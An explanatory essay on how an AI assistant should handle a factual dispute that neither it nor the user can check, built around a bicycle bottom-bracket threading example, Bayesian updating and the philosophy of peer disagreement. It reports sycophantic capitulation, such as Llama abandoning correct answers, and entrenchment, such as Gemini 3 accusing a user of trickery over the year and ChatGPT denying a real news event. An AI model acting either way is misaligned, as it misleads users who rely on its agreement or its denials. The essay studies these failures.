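# How an AI assistant should handle a factual dispute with a user when neither can check the answer directly

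## The dispute and the three possible responses

Users sometimes tell an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that its answer to a factual question is wrong. Usually someone can settle the dispute by searching or looking at a document. The dispute is harder to settle when neither the user nor the assistant can check the fact during the conversation. The assistant then has only what it already knew and what the user has told it. It can concede, keep its answer, or propose a check that would distinguish between the two claims.

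### A dispute over a bicycle frame

Suppose a user is restoring an Italian racing frame from the 1970s and wants to order a new bottom bracket, the bearing assembly on which the cranks turn. It screws into a tube at the base of the frame, called the bottom-bracket shell, and different shells have different threads. The assistant cannot see the bicycle, so it goes by the country and decade and answers that the shell has Italian threading. The user replies that it is English. The user cannot check now either, because the frame is at home, the user is at work, and the old parts still cover the threads.

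Both thread standards are real. *Sheldon Brown's Threaded Bicycle Bottom Bracket Crib Sheet* gives the dimensions below, and BikeRadar's *What is the difference between an Italian and BSA bottom bracket?* gives the same widths and thread directions.

| | Italian | English (also British, BSA or ISO) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual shell width | 70 mm | 68 mm |
| Thread diameter | 36 mm | 1.370 or 1.375 in (about 35 mm) |
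| Threads per inch | 24 | 24 |
| Drive side (the side with the chain) | right-hand thread | left-hand thread |
| Other side | right-hand thread | right-hand thread |

One of the two possible mistakes can do more damage than the other. If the frame is Italian and the user orders English parts, the cups (the threaded rings that hold the bearings) fall through the shell, and the user loses some postage. If the frame is English and the user orders Italian parts, the cups are too large and the thread will not start. A user who trusts the assistant may then try to force them in with a longer wrench, and Allen warns in *Choosing and installing a cartridge bottom bracket* that forcing a fit damages the threading. Removing the old parts carries a similar risk. The drive-side cup unscrews clockwise from an English shell and anticlockwise from an Italian one, so a user who is wrong about the frame will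 tighten the cup while trying to remove it.

The widths in the table are only the usual ones. Some English shells are 73 mm wide, and a contributor to Bike Forums cautions that width is not a reliable guide to threading. Another contributor reports that Campagnolo's Record cups almost always have the thread size marked on the outside, which would be a better clue if this frame has them.

### Conceding, holding and proposing a check

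An assistant concedes when it gives up its answer, or adopts the user's, after the user objects. It might write, "All right, English. You know this frame and I don't, so I'd order the English part."

Holding means the assistant keeps its answer after the user objects: "I still think it's Italian. Racing frames built in Italy in those years mostly were, and I haven't heard a reason to think yours is an exception."

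Proposing a check means naming a step that someone can take and whose result is more likely if one side is right than if the other is. For example, the assistant could say, "I lean towards Italian, but I can't see the frame. Before you order, you could measure the width of the shell. About 70 mm would favour Italian, and about 68 mm would favour English." Just asking the user to double-check is not enough, because it doesn't tell them what to do or how to interpret the result.

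All of these replies open with the assistant's position, but *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that language models correcting a false assertion tend to mix affirmation with disagreement until the disagreement is hard to find. A reply that first praises the user's point and repeats "Italian" four sentences later leaves the user unsure which part to order.

Whether conceding or holding is a fault depends on the evidence. If the user writes only "Are you sure?", giving up the Italian answer is capitulation, which means conceding when the objection does not supply enough evidence to justify it. Keeping the answer is justified firmness, provided the assistant had decent grounds to begin with. Suppose the user instead reports that the old cups are stamped "1.370 x 24", which is the English size. The assistant then has good reason to give up its answer, and keeping it would be entrenchment,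 which means holding when the evidence calls for a change of answer or of confidence. An assistant can be entrenched even when it is right to keep its answer, if it should have become less sure of it.

The test in each case is the evidence available when the assistant replies. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) defend this standard because the model does not have the true answer, credible evidence sometimes points the wrong way, and an unsupported assertion is sometimes true. On this view, an assistant that switches its answer to English because the user sounded annoyed has capitulated, even if the frame turns out to be English. A user with a ruined frame may find that standard cold. Still, the assistant cannot act on information it lacks, and following the user's tone will do worse over many disputes than following evidence.

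Much depends on what the objection contains. A bare challenge, such as "Are you sure?", gives no new information. An evidence-bearing challenge includes a reason, source or observation relevant to the question. Some objections fall between the two. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 logged conversations turn by turn, using categories that separate users who only point out an error from users who also tell the model how to correct it. Even a correction may come without evidence. "No, it's English" gives a different answer but no reason for it, so how far it should move the assistant depends on how likely this particular user is to know the answer.

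Entrenchment does happen. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 before its release, he could not persuade it that the year was 2025. Its training data ended in 2024 and it had no connection to the internet. The model accused him of trickery, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. It accepted the news headlines he gave as proof only after he switched on its search tool, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*. Even without search, the model should not have held to its answer. Developers release models after their training data end, so a model with data up to 2024 should expect its users to be writing later than that.

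### What it means to have no ground truth at hand

A factual dispute has a true answer even when neither party can look it up or observe it directly during the conversation. The shell, for example, has one thread or the other. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models judge their own reliability, includes fifty multiple-choice questions about facts of this type. Its example question asks for the colour of a kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 28% right, while blind guessing among four options would give 25%.

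The researchers could mark those answers because they had an answer key, meaning correct answers known to the experimenter but to neither party in the conversation. Experiments on challenged assistants commonly rely on one. In their main tests, Shapira and colleagues took exam questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong option, so they knew that every switch to that option replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Neither the assistant in the bicycle dispute nor an outsider reading the conversation would have an answer key. A key lets researchers count errors, but it does not by itself show that a reply was unreasonable given the evidence the model had.

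Disputes over taste or values fall outside the problem. If the user and the assistant disagree about whether the frame looks better in its original paint, no check could settle the question. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describes how hard it is even to measure undue agreement when "there is no right answer to violate". A dispute about whether a repaint would lower the resale price does count, because that is a factual question.

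With web search and other tools, far fewer disputes are uncheckable. An assistant with search can look up the date of a treaty instead of arguing from memory, and one that can read images could read the stamp on the cup from a photograph. But assistants don't always use the tools they have. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked ChatGPT about the capture, and ChatGPT denied it. Two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) attributes the difference to routing systems that decide, for each query, whether a search is worth running. An objection from the user seems a good reason to run one.

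Search can't settle several kinds of dispute. For very recent events, there may be nothing reliable to find yet. Private facts, such as the threading on a user's bike frame, aren't on any web page. Other facts were never recorded, as when a previous owner had a worn English shell recut with the larger Italian thread and told nobody.

Sources can also conflict. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, had expert annotators compare search results for 458 queries. For 182 of the queries, the pages gave incompatible answers. In 62 of these cases some pages were out of date, in 5 some were probably false, and in the other 115 opinions or research findings clashed. The researchers drew on queries prone to conflict, so the proportion is a poor guide to ordinary searches. A newer page usually settles a conflict with an outdated one, but two parties who find contradictory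 studies may be no closer to agreement than before they searched.

### Where an assistant's answer comes from

An AI assistant runs on a language model. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text (pretraining), then refine it for conversation and other tasks (post-training). Its answers to factual questions draw on information stored in its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on the conversation, and on any search results.

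This process works badly for facts that are rare and follow no pattern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use birthdays as their example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should be expected to give false answers for at least 20% of birthdays. They argue that post-training does not fix this because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. When they asked an open model for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The bicycle answer has better support, since Italian frames do tend to have Italian threads. But the user cannot tell whether a confident "It's Italian" is based on a solid pattern or a guess.

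Credence is the degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. A credence of 0.7 in Italian threading leaves 0.3 for English and all other standards combined. The word needs some care when applied to an assistant, because a model's statement of confidence is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence, but not how often people are right when they express it.

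Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the claims turn out true. If an assistant is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it makes with 0.7 confidence are correct. ffrench-Constant and colleagues compared 15 models using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, and lower is better. Someone who guessed blindly among four options and reported 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875. The best two models scored 0.103, and five scored worse than 0.1875.

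Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found a much larger gap on research mathematics. Across 87 open problems, the model estimated its chance of resolving each one at 0.617 on average, but it resolved about 10% of them. Its estimates were far too high, but they were still somewhat informative, because it tended to give higher chances to the problems it went on to resolve.

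Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards the responses people prefer. Reinforcement learning needs a numerical score, and nobody can write a formula for a good reply, so developers collect human comparisons between responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. Its predictions serve as the score. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes this as a model of human preferences acting as the reward function. In a dispute like the one over the frame, the people comparing two replies would not know the threading either. They could judge each reply's reasoning and manner, but not whether it was true.

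Sycophancy is the accommodation of a user's beliefs or preferences at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists very different ways researchers have measured it, including agreement with false claims, endorsement of a user's conduct in a personal quarrel, and support for a user's politics. Only the first bears directly on a factual dispute. An observer can identify capitulation from the conversation and the evidence in it, while sycophancy is a broader tendency that may cause it. A common explanation is that training on human preferences teaches models to seek approval. Shapira and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation, because the models they tested also gave up correct answers when the false claim came from someone other than the user.

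## Conceding: the user's objection as evidence

When the user replies "No, it's English" without giving a reason, the assistant still learns that the owner of this frame thinks the threads are English. Owners often have some reason to think so. A mechanic may have mentioned it, or the last bottom bracket they bought may have been English and fitted. The assistant has only a generalisation about frames from that country and decade.

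Users have a similar advantage in many disputes. They can often see the object or remember handling it. They know local facts, such as which hospital entrance is closed this month, and they may have read news published after the assistant's training data ended. The user also has to pay if the part is wrong, and so has a reason to think before contradicting the assistant. But this reason is only weak evidence that the user is right about the threads, since people misremember even things that matter to them.

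One report about a particular case can rightly overturn a very confident generalisation. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines a lottery with a million tickets. Each ticket carries three numbers, and their sum is the ticket's entry. A man adds up the numbers on his friend's ticket, compares the sum with the winning number in the newspaper, and finds no match. His friend then adds them up herself and announces that she has won. Provided he can rule out a joke, his confidence that the ticket lost should fall far below the million-to-one level, because at least one of them has added wrongly and he has no reason to think it was her. An assistant in a dispute with a user starts with much less confidence than he did, and it hasn't examined the particular case.

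### Conciliationism

Conciliationism is the view that when an epistemic peer, meaning someone about as well placed to judge, disagrees with people, they should become less confident and move towards the peer's opinion. In Christensen's best-known example, friends are splitting a restaurant bill evenly. One works out in his head that each share, including tip, is $43, and another gets $45. Over many dinners the two have been right equally often when they disagreed, and neither is more tired or has drunk more tonight. Christensen thinks the first diner should now treat $43 and $45 as about equally likely.

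This holds even if $43 is correct. Christensen compares the diner to a doctor who has just worked out a dose when she learns that someone had given her a drug that causes 99% of people to make mistakes in such tasks. She must get the dose checked even if she is in the unaffected 1%, because she can't tell that she is. Similarly, an assistant with the right answer can have good evidence that the answer is wrong.

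*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) defends the equal weight view, on which a peer's conclusion deserves as much weight as one's own. Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. Suppose one of them counts the other as a peer, yet is 70% confident of being right each time they disagree. After enough disagreements, he would be almost certain that he was the better judge, with no evidence except the disagreements themselves. Elga calls this absurd. An assistant that disputes facts with thousands of users could make the same mistake by counting each dispute as another user error. Elga adds that a similar argument rules out giving one's own judgment less weight than a peer's, so the equal weight view does not support always yielding to the user.

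Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* describes a requirement, called Independence, that stops people from dismissing a peer by pointing out that the peer is wrong. When someone judges how far to trust another person's opinion on a question, they must not rely on the reasoning behind their own answer to it. The assistant would break this rule if it reasoned, "The frame is Italian, the user says English, so this user is unreliable about frames." Christensen's earlier paper shows that a diner of ordinary ability could use such reasoning to ignore seventeen expert calculators who all got $45.

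Independence still lets the assistant consider how reliable its *method* is. In a variant of the restaurant case, the friend says each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. The diner can reasonably keep his answer, because checking a share against the total is much less prone to error than mental arithmetic, and the friend probably hasn't done it. Similarly, the assistant could keep its answer if a user insisted that the thread was 70 mm across, because that is about twice the diameter of either standard and the user has probably confused it with the width of an Italian shell. No similar check rules out the answer "English".

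Philosophers who defend steadfast views reject some or all of this and hold that the original evidence can justify keeping an answer when a peer disagrees.

### The objection in Bayesian terms

Conciliationism gives a direction but no exact amount. Bayes' rule supplies one:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of English threading are the credence in English divided by the credence in Italian. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the user's objection if the frame is English divided by its probability if the frame is Italian.

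Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.70 in Italian threading and, for simplicity, 0.30 in English and zero in any other standard. Suppose also that a user with an English frame would say "English" with probability 0.6, since some owners don't know or don't bother to object, and that a user with an Italian frame would say it by mistake with probability 0.2. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3. The prior odds of English are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43, and multiplying by 3 gives posterior odds of about 1.29. The assistant's credence should now be about 0.56 in English and 0.44 in Italian, which makes the user slightly more likely to be right.

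A bare challenge such as "Are you sure?" is much weaker evidence. People may ask it a little more often when an answer is wrong, so suppose they are 1.2 times as likely to ask it then. Confidence in the answer "Italian" falls only to about 0.66.

These inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. The table shows the credence in Italian after the objection for three starting credences and three likelihood ratios.

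| Credence in Italian before | Ratio 1.2 | Ratio 3 | Ratio 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.43 |

Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so 0.06 and 0.02 would give the same result as 0.6 and 0.2. The chance that a user would say "English" about an Italian frame is usually the more important of the two. If every owner of an English frame objected, the ratio would rise only from 3 to 5. If owners of Italian frames made the mistake 5% of the time instead of 20%, it would rise to 12. To judge how strong an objection is, the assistant should mainly consider how often people make such a claim when it is false.

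The starting credence matters as much. From 0.70, any ratio above about 2.3 puts English ahead, but from 0.90 the ratio has to exceed 9. An overconfident assistant will therefore hold to its answer too often, even if it does the rest of the calculation correctly. If the assistant's answers at 0.70 confidence are right only 60% of the time, the top row of the table applies.

Nobody has the exact figures in a real conversation. *A new heuristic to update on the credences of others* treats another person's credence as evidence to update on with Bayes' rule, but it acknowledges that the full calculation is generally too demanding and offers a shortcut. For an assistant, a rough ratio may be enough, because a stamp reading "1.370 x 24" is much stronger evidence than "Are you sure?"

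### Are the user and the assistant peers?

The assistant and the user are not peers in most respects. The assistant was trained on far more text about thread standards than the user will ever read, and the user has spent years with the bicycle. But Elga counts two people as peers about a claim if, supposing they disagree about it, they are equally likely to be mistaken, whatever their general abilities. In the worked example, the user is right with probability 0.56 given that the two disagree, which makes the user slightly better than a peer on this question.

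A small advantage of that kind can change what someone should do. Christensen imagines a doctor who is 65% confident of one diagnosis, while a colleague is 65% confident of the only alternative. If the doctor knows the colleague is slightly more reliable, he should treat the patient for the colleague's diagnosis, even though only his own reasoning feels compelling to him. Christensen suggests he ask what he would want if he were the patient.

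An assistant seldom knows how reliable a particular user is. Christensen considers two rules for such cases. Under the first, people must move towards the other person's view unless they have independent reason to think themselves better placed to judge. He rejects this rule because if a stranger disputed nearly all of someone's beliefs, that person would have no independent reason left to think themselves better placed, and would have to doubt everything. Under the second, which he prefers, people must move to the extent that they have good independent reason to think the other person is well placed to judge. A user's anonymity alone therefore gives the assistant no reason to defer.

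However, there is often good reason to trust even a stranger. Christensen (2007) argues that a fairly random person's opinion is worth having unless one is among the best informed on the question. The assistant is among the best informed on how many threads per inch an English shell has, but it knows relatively little about what is inside this particular shell, so almost any owner's opinion on that deserves some weight.

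How much weight an objection deserves can depend on the circumstances of the dispute. Elga gives the example of a friend who can't think straight in hot weather, and who is therefore probably the one mistaken in a disagreement on a hot day. The user in the bicycle dispute can't see the threads, so their answer, "English", comes from memory or from something they heard. It deserves less weight than the same answer from someone looking at the bare shell.

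The user may also have better information than the assistant and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Elga separates trust in someone's information from trust in their judgment. In his example, he has been secretly seeding the clouds, and a good weather forecaster doesn't know. He should believe what she *would* believe if she knew. Suppose the user explains, "It's English, because the previous owner told me it has 24 threads per inch." The assistant can accept the report completely, but both standards have 24 threads per inch, so the report doesn't help identify which one this is. The user's reason is weaker evidence than the bare assertion seemed to be. The assistant should undo most of its earlier change, because the ratio of 3 reflected the chance that the user had a better reason.

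### Repeated objections and claims of expertise

Suppose the user now writes "It's English" a second time, and then a third. If the assistant multiplied the odds of English by 3 after each message, its credence in Italian would fall from 0.70 to 0.44, then to 0.21 and 0.08. That would be a serious error, because the same person is reporting the same belief from the same source each time. The second message has its own likelihood ratio, which depends on how often people repeat themselves when they are right and when they are wrong. If users who have said "English" once would say it again with probability 0.9 when it is true and 0.8 when it is false, the ratio is about 1.1, and credence in Italian falls only from 0.44 to 0.41. Some of that drop is reasonable, since a user who has reconsidered and still disagrees provides a little more evidence.

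A second person can add much more. Elga accepts that the verdict of 99 peers should far outweigh one's own if they reached it independently. A mechanic who once removed the cups from this frame would count as a new source, but a friend who only heard "English" from the user would not.

Repeated disagreement about different facts can weaken an objection. Christensen imagines that 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time and the other 1% are right only 1% of the time. A man knows that his almanac is one of the good ones, but a stranger's almanac contradicts one of its entries. For yes-or-no facts with independent errors, his confidence in that entry should drop from 0.98 to about 0.60. If the stranger's almanac then contradicts his on sixteen more unrelated facts, it is almost certainly one of the bad ones, and his confidence in the original entry should rise above 0.99.

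An assistant might apply Christensen's reasoning to a user who rejects everything it says. That reasoning works only if the almanac's owner has independent grounds for being sure that his almanac is good, and if the disputed facts are unrelated. Both conditions failed in Gemini 3's dispute over the year, because the age of its training data explained why it rejected every headline.

If a user says, "I've been a bike mechanic for twenty years", the assistant can't check the claim but should take it into account. Suppose that half of the users who say this are telling the truth, that real mechanics call an Italian frame English only 5% of the time, and that the others make this mistake 20% of the time, as before. If both groups call an English frame English 60% of the time, the combined likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.125 = 4.8. The assistant's credence that the frame is Italian falls to 0.33,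 compared with 0.44 for an ordinary user and 0.16 for a mechanic whose word it could confirm.

The discount fits Christensen's more general rule that how far an objection moves people should depend on how sincere, well informed and sound in reasoning they take the other person to be, and also on how strong their reasons are for thinking so. A single unsupported sentence is a weak reason to believe that a user is a mechanic. Anyone can write one, and if an assistant gave it full weight, many more users would soon falsely claim to be mechanics. Even real expertise may not help, because a mechanic who has never seen this frame is probably relying on country and decade, as the assistant did. An untrained owner who has read the stamp on the cup knows more than either.

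### Does conciliationism undermine itself?

Many able philosophers reject conciliationism, so a conciliationist who counts them as peers should, by the view's own standard, become less confident in it. Christensen accepted this in his 2007 paper, writing that if half of his peers read the paper carefully and remained unconvinced, it might be less than fully rational for him to stay as confident as he was.

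A conciliatory view could be true even if we lost confidence in it, but Elga (2007), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, argued that such views also give incoherent advice. Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, gives an example. A philosopher lowers her credence in a theory from 0.9 to 0.52 because her peers disagree with her. She then learns that they also disagree with her about conciliationism, so she becomes less confident in that too. But conciliationism was her only reason for lowering her credence in the theory, so she now has a reason to raise it again, and following conciliationism seems to require her to violate it.

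Elga's solution is that people should give ground on many other matters, but not on how to respond to disagreement. Christensen finds this unsatisfying, because reasoning about disagreement is no less prone to error than the rest of philosophy. He replies that the argument against giving ground would also refute the modest principle that someone who has thought about a hard question for ten minutes should lose some confidence on learning that many smarter people, after long and independent thought, all reached the opposite answer. He concludes that two sound ideals can conflict. People should take evidence of their own mistakes seriously, and they should believe what they think the evidence supports. They may be unable to satisfy both when the evidence of a mistake concerns the first ideal itself.

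Dixon (2024), in *No hope for conciliationism*, still maintains that the available replies almost certainly fail, and Gausselin (2024), in *Conciliationism and the Peer-undermining Problem*, develops a related problem that most of them don't address. The best reply for an assistant seems to be the narrower one that it can learn from a bicycle's owner without a universal rule about peers. The owner's objection is evidence because owners say "English" more often when the frame is English than when it isn't, and that would be true even if every philosopher rejected conciliationism. Mulligan, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, likewise favours a Bayesian approach over a general rule to concede or hold. Someone could dispute Bayes' rule too, but that would be a problem for learning from any evidence, including the stamp on the cup.

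### Lowering a credence without announcing that the user is right

After the user's first objection, the assistant's credence in Italian has dropped from 0.70 to 0.44. "You're right, it's English" would still be a bad report of its view, because that suggests near certainty and the assistant's credence in English is only 0.56. Christensen similarly thinks the diner in the restaurant should suspend judgment between $43 and $45, and should disbelieve $43 only if a few more peers also get $45. Here the evidence supports giving up the Italian answer, but not adopting the user's. The assistant could say, "You may well be right. I was going by where and when the frame was made, and you know it better than I do. I'd now call it close to even, perhaps leaning English."

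The gap is wider after a bare challenge, when the assistant should still have a credence of 0.66 in the Italian answer. It could reasonably keep that answer and admit some doubt.

Overstating the concession also misleads the user by making their own belief look independently supported. As Christensen points out, agreement from a reliable friend is a reason to become more confident, so a user who hears "You're right" may reasonably take it as a second opinion. But the assistant changed its mind only because of what the user said. With that added confidence, the user may now order the part without measuring anything.

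The assistant can also defer to the user about what to do without agreeing about the fact. Suppose the order has to go in today, and wrongly ordering Italian parts would cost the user four times as much on average as wrongly ordering English ones, because of the risk to the frame. Then English parts are the better order whenever the assistant's credence that the frame is English is above 0.2. They were the better order even before the user objected, when the assistant still thought the frame was probably Italian.

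## Holding: when disagreement is not a reason to change

The user's word carried weight in the dispute over threading because the user knew the frame and the assistant had never seen it. Many users who disagree have no such advantage. Suppose the shell turns out to be Italian, and the user starts removing the old cups in a basement with no signal, helped by an assistant that runs offline on the phone. The assistant says the drive-side cup unscrews anticlockwise, and the user replies that it unscrews clockwise. The question is about a published standard, so owning the bicycle does little to help the user answer it. The user is probably remembering an English frame.

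The philosopher Thomas Kelly made some of the best-known arguments for keeping an answer in a dispute like this. He first defended a strong version of this view and later a more moderate one.

### Kelly's right-reasons view

In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, Kelly (2006) argues that a peer's disagreement alone does not make it unreasonable for someone who has thoroughly examined the evidence to keep their belief. Philosophers call this the right-reasons view because whether someone should keep a belief depends on whether they have responded correctly to the evidence. If two people have the same evidence and only one has judged it well, that person may keep their belief and the other should change theirs.

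The main argument against Kelly is based on symmetry. Neither peer is cleverer or better informed, so neither seems entitled to favour their own answer. Kelly replies that the symmetry ends once they judge the evidence, because one of them judges it better and that difference should matter. That peer need not claim to be the better judge in general, just as a chess player can beat an equal. Christensen's Independence requirement rules out this reply because the reply relies on the reasoning that the other peer disputes.

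Kelly also asks why actual disagreement should matter more than possible disagreement. Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two. He imagines a world with the same arguments in which everyone who has studied the problem happens to favour one box. He thinks a student who knew all the arguments should reach the same conclusion in both worlds, because the number of people on each side adds nothing to the arguments. Similarly, an assistant could have asked itself "Are you sure?" before the user did. The question may be a good prompt to review its reasons, but it doesn't weaken them.

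An assistant that gives weight to both a user's reasons and the user's belief also risks counting the same evidence twice. An insurer charges teenagers more because they drive recklessly on average, but if it knew exactly how recklessly one teenager drove, that driver's age would be irrelevant. Likewise, a person's belief is most useful as evidence when their reasons are unknown. If the user explains that the cup must unscrew clockwise because the one on their old English frame did, the assistant can assess that reason directly and need not give extra weight to the user's confidence in it. Kelly doesn't consider this argument decisive, and he adds that even if a peer's belief counts as further evidence, the original evidence still counts too.

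He ends by imagining how he might give up his own view for a bad reason. After a talk, every questioner tells him that he is clearly wrong. Nobody offers a convincing argument, but he feels more and more isolated and gives in. He would now call that a capitulation to "brute psychological pressure". An assistant does much the same if it changes its answer when the user says "No, clockwise" for the third time.

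The right-reasons view does not support an assistant that insists on Italian threading when the owner says English. Kelly's view concerns disagreements between peers who are equally familiar with the evidence, and he accepts that people should defer to someone who has relevant evidence they lack. His view is also hard to use as a rule. An assistant that has judged the evidence badly may be as confident as one that has judged it well, so if a developer tells both to keep their answers when they are right, both will keep them.

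### The total evidence view

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) moved some way towards conciliationism. He no longer accepted that someone who has judged the evidence correctly can give a peer's opinion no weight at all. Suppose a mathematician proves a famous conjecture, and one colleague after another examines the proof and independently declares it unsound. By the end it would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain, even though the proof is sound. The first colleague's verdict must then have counted for something, because otherwise she could have dismissed each of them in turn.

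He still rejects the equal weight view. In one of his cases, two peers share evidence against a hypothesis. One gives it a credence of 0.2, which is what the evidence supports, and the other misjudges the evidence and gives it 0.8. Splitting the difference takes both to 0.5, as though the evidence they started with no longer mattered. In another case the evidence supports 0.3, but the peers misjudge it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. Splitting the difference takes them to 0.8, and on the equal weight view 0.8 is then reasonable, although both of them badly misjudged the evidence.

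On Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, people should consider both the original evidence and how others have judged it. Which matters more depends on the case. A genuine proof can outweigh one colleague's doubts, but the opinions of enough peers can outweigh almost any original evidence. When two peers disagree and the evidence strongly favours one side, Kelly expects the reasonable credence to lie between 0.5 and what the evidence supported at first. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* replies that equal weight is itself a way of taking the total evidence into account, but defends this only tentatively for people whose initial credence was wrong.

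Kelly gives no formula, but the Bayesian calculation for the threading dispute fits his view well. The original evidence sets the starting credence, and the objection supplies the likelihood ratio. For the direction of the Italian cup, the assistant might start at 0.99. If the user's objection has a ratio of 3, as it did for the threading, the assistant's credence falls only to 0.97. The ratio would have to exceed 99 to make "clockwise" more likely. So the assistant should hold its answer, with slightly less confidence.

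### Why users need an assistant that can hold

A starting credence of 0.99 is reasonable only for some facts. Kalai and colleagues' work on birthdays suggests that models are least reliable on facts that appear only once in their training text, but the direction of a standard screw thread appears in many manuals and repair guides. On facts repeated that often, the assistant is likely to be more reliable than a user working from memory, so deferring to users would make its answers worse.

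A wrong concession can also be dangerous. If the assistant writes "You're right, clockwise", the user will tighten the cup, find that it doesn't move, and perhaps fetch a longer wrench. Conceding would be much worse if the user insisted that it is safe to mix bleach with ammonia.

Conceding under pressure also makes the assistant's agreement poor evidence that the user is right. If an assistant agrees with every user who complains, they will read "You're right" whether or not they are right, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and they learn nothing. If it agrees with 80% of the complaining users who are right and 60% of those who are wrong, the ratio is still only 1.33. Many people ask "Are you sure?" to find out how far to trust an answer, and an assistant that gives way at that point can't tell them.

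*Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated*, a forum post, describes one of Meta's Llama models conceding to users whose objections contained no argument. The model did not rework the mathematics before conceding. Its concessions were shortest in the condition where it conceded most often, whereas re-checking would have made them longer there.

### What developers ask of their models

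In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable version of ChatGPT's model. The company publishes the rules for its models in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for how they behave. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Model Spec a "north star" and write that OpenAI is still working to bring its systems closer to it. The rules are therefore a better guide to how OpenAI wants its models to behave than to how they do behave.

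In the edition of 27 October 2025, which the company has since revised, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant not to change its stance solely to agree with the user. It also says the substance of a factual answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. Both rules support holding a position when the user disagrees without giving evidence, but they don't require holding it against evidence. The word "solely" also leaves room to treat a user's word as evidence when the user is well placed to know. A user's annoyance is not enough to justify changing the answer, because OpenAI lets users override its rule against misleading them only by explicit instruction.

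One of OpenAI's examples shows how an assistant should hold its position. A user asserts that the Earth is flat, the assistant mentions the scientific consensus, and the user repeats the claim. In the approved reply, the assistant restates the consensus and adds that it isn't there to persuade anyone. This case is easy because the shape of the Earth is public knowledge, and the user can't have private information about it, as the owner of a frame can about the frame.

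OpenAI also asks the assistant to express uncertainty whenever doing so should affect what the user does, and to take more care when a mistake would be costly. By default the assistant should use phrases such as "I think" instead of percentages. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

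When to hedge depends on how much better one outcome is than another, which the ranking doesn't show. Suppose the user gains *a* when the assistant states a right answer confidently instead of hedging it, and loses *b* when it does the same with a wrong answer. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, confidence is better only when *p* is greater than *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*). If *b* is four times *a*, the threshold is 0.8. The assistant should then hedge its answer about the threading after a bare challenge, when its credence is 0.66, but can be confident about the direction of the cup.

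Several of OpenAI's examples come close to proposing a check. The assistant asks the user for the name of the medicine when shown a blurry photograph of a pill bottle, and recommends a suitable tool when asked for a computation it can't do reliably from memory. In both examples, the user is asking a first question and hasn't disputed anything. OpenAI also tells the assistant to acknowledge significant errors at once, but the worked examples concern the capital of Australia and a pair of equations, where a model can find the mistake itself. OpenAI's rules on honesty and accuracy don't cover how to respond when a user reports an error that neither side can confirm.

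Anthropic comes closer to addressing that case. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, it asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, which rules out both giving in and refusing to move without good reason. In May 2025, Anthropic published the system prompt for Claude Opus 4, the standing instructions the model receives at the start of each conversation. In that prompt, it told the model to think carefully before accepting a correction, because users make mistakes too. Claude could follow that instruction and either concede or hold its position. Anthropic didn't ask for a concrete check or explain what to do if careful thought leaves the matter open. It also told Claude neither to agree nor to disagree with claims about events after its training data ended.

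### Rejecting true reports of recent events

Holding can go badly wrong when the user is right about something recent. Gemini 3 rejected Karpathy's statement that the year was 2025, and ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture hours after it happened. Neither model had any record of what it was told because its training data ended before then, at its training cut-off, but that doesn't justify the denials.

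The lack of a record counts against a claim only if the assistant would probably have a record if the claim were true. If US forces had captured a president in 2019, an assistant with training data up to 2025 would almost certainly have learned of it, so having no record would be strong evidence that it didn't happen. The same assistant would have no record of a capture in 2026 whether or not it happened, so the lack of a record has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence either way. The assistant should then go by how plausible the event is and how often people report such things falsely.

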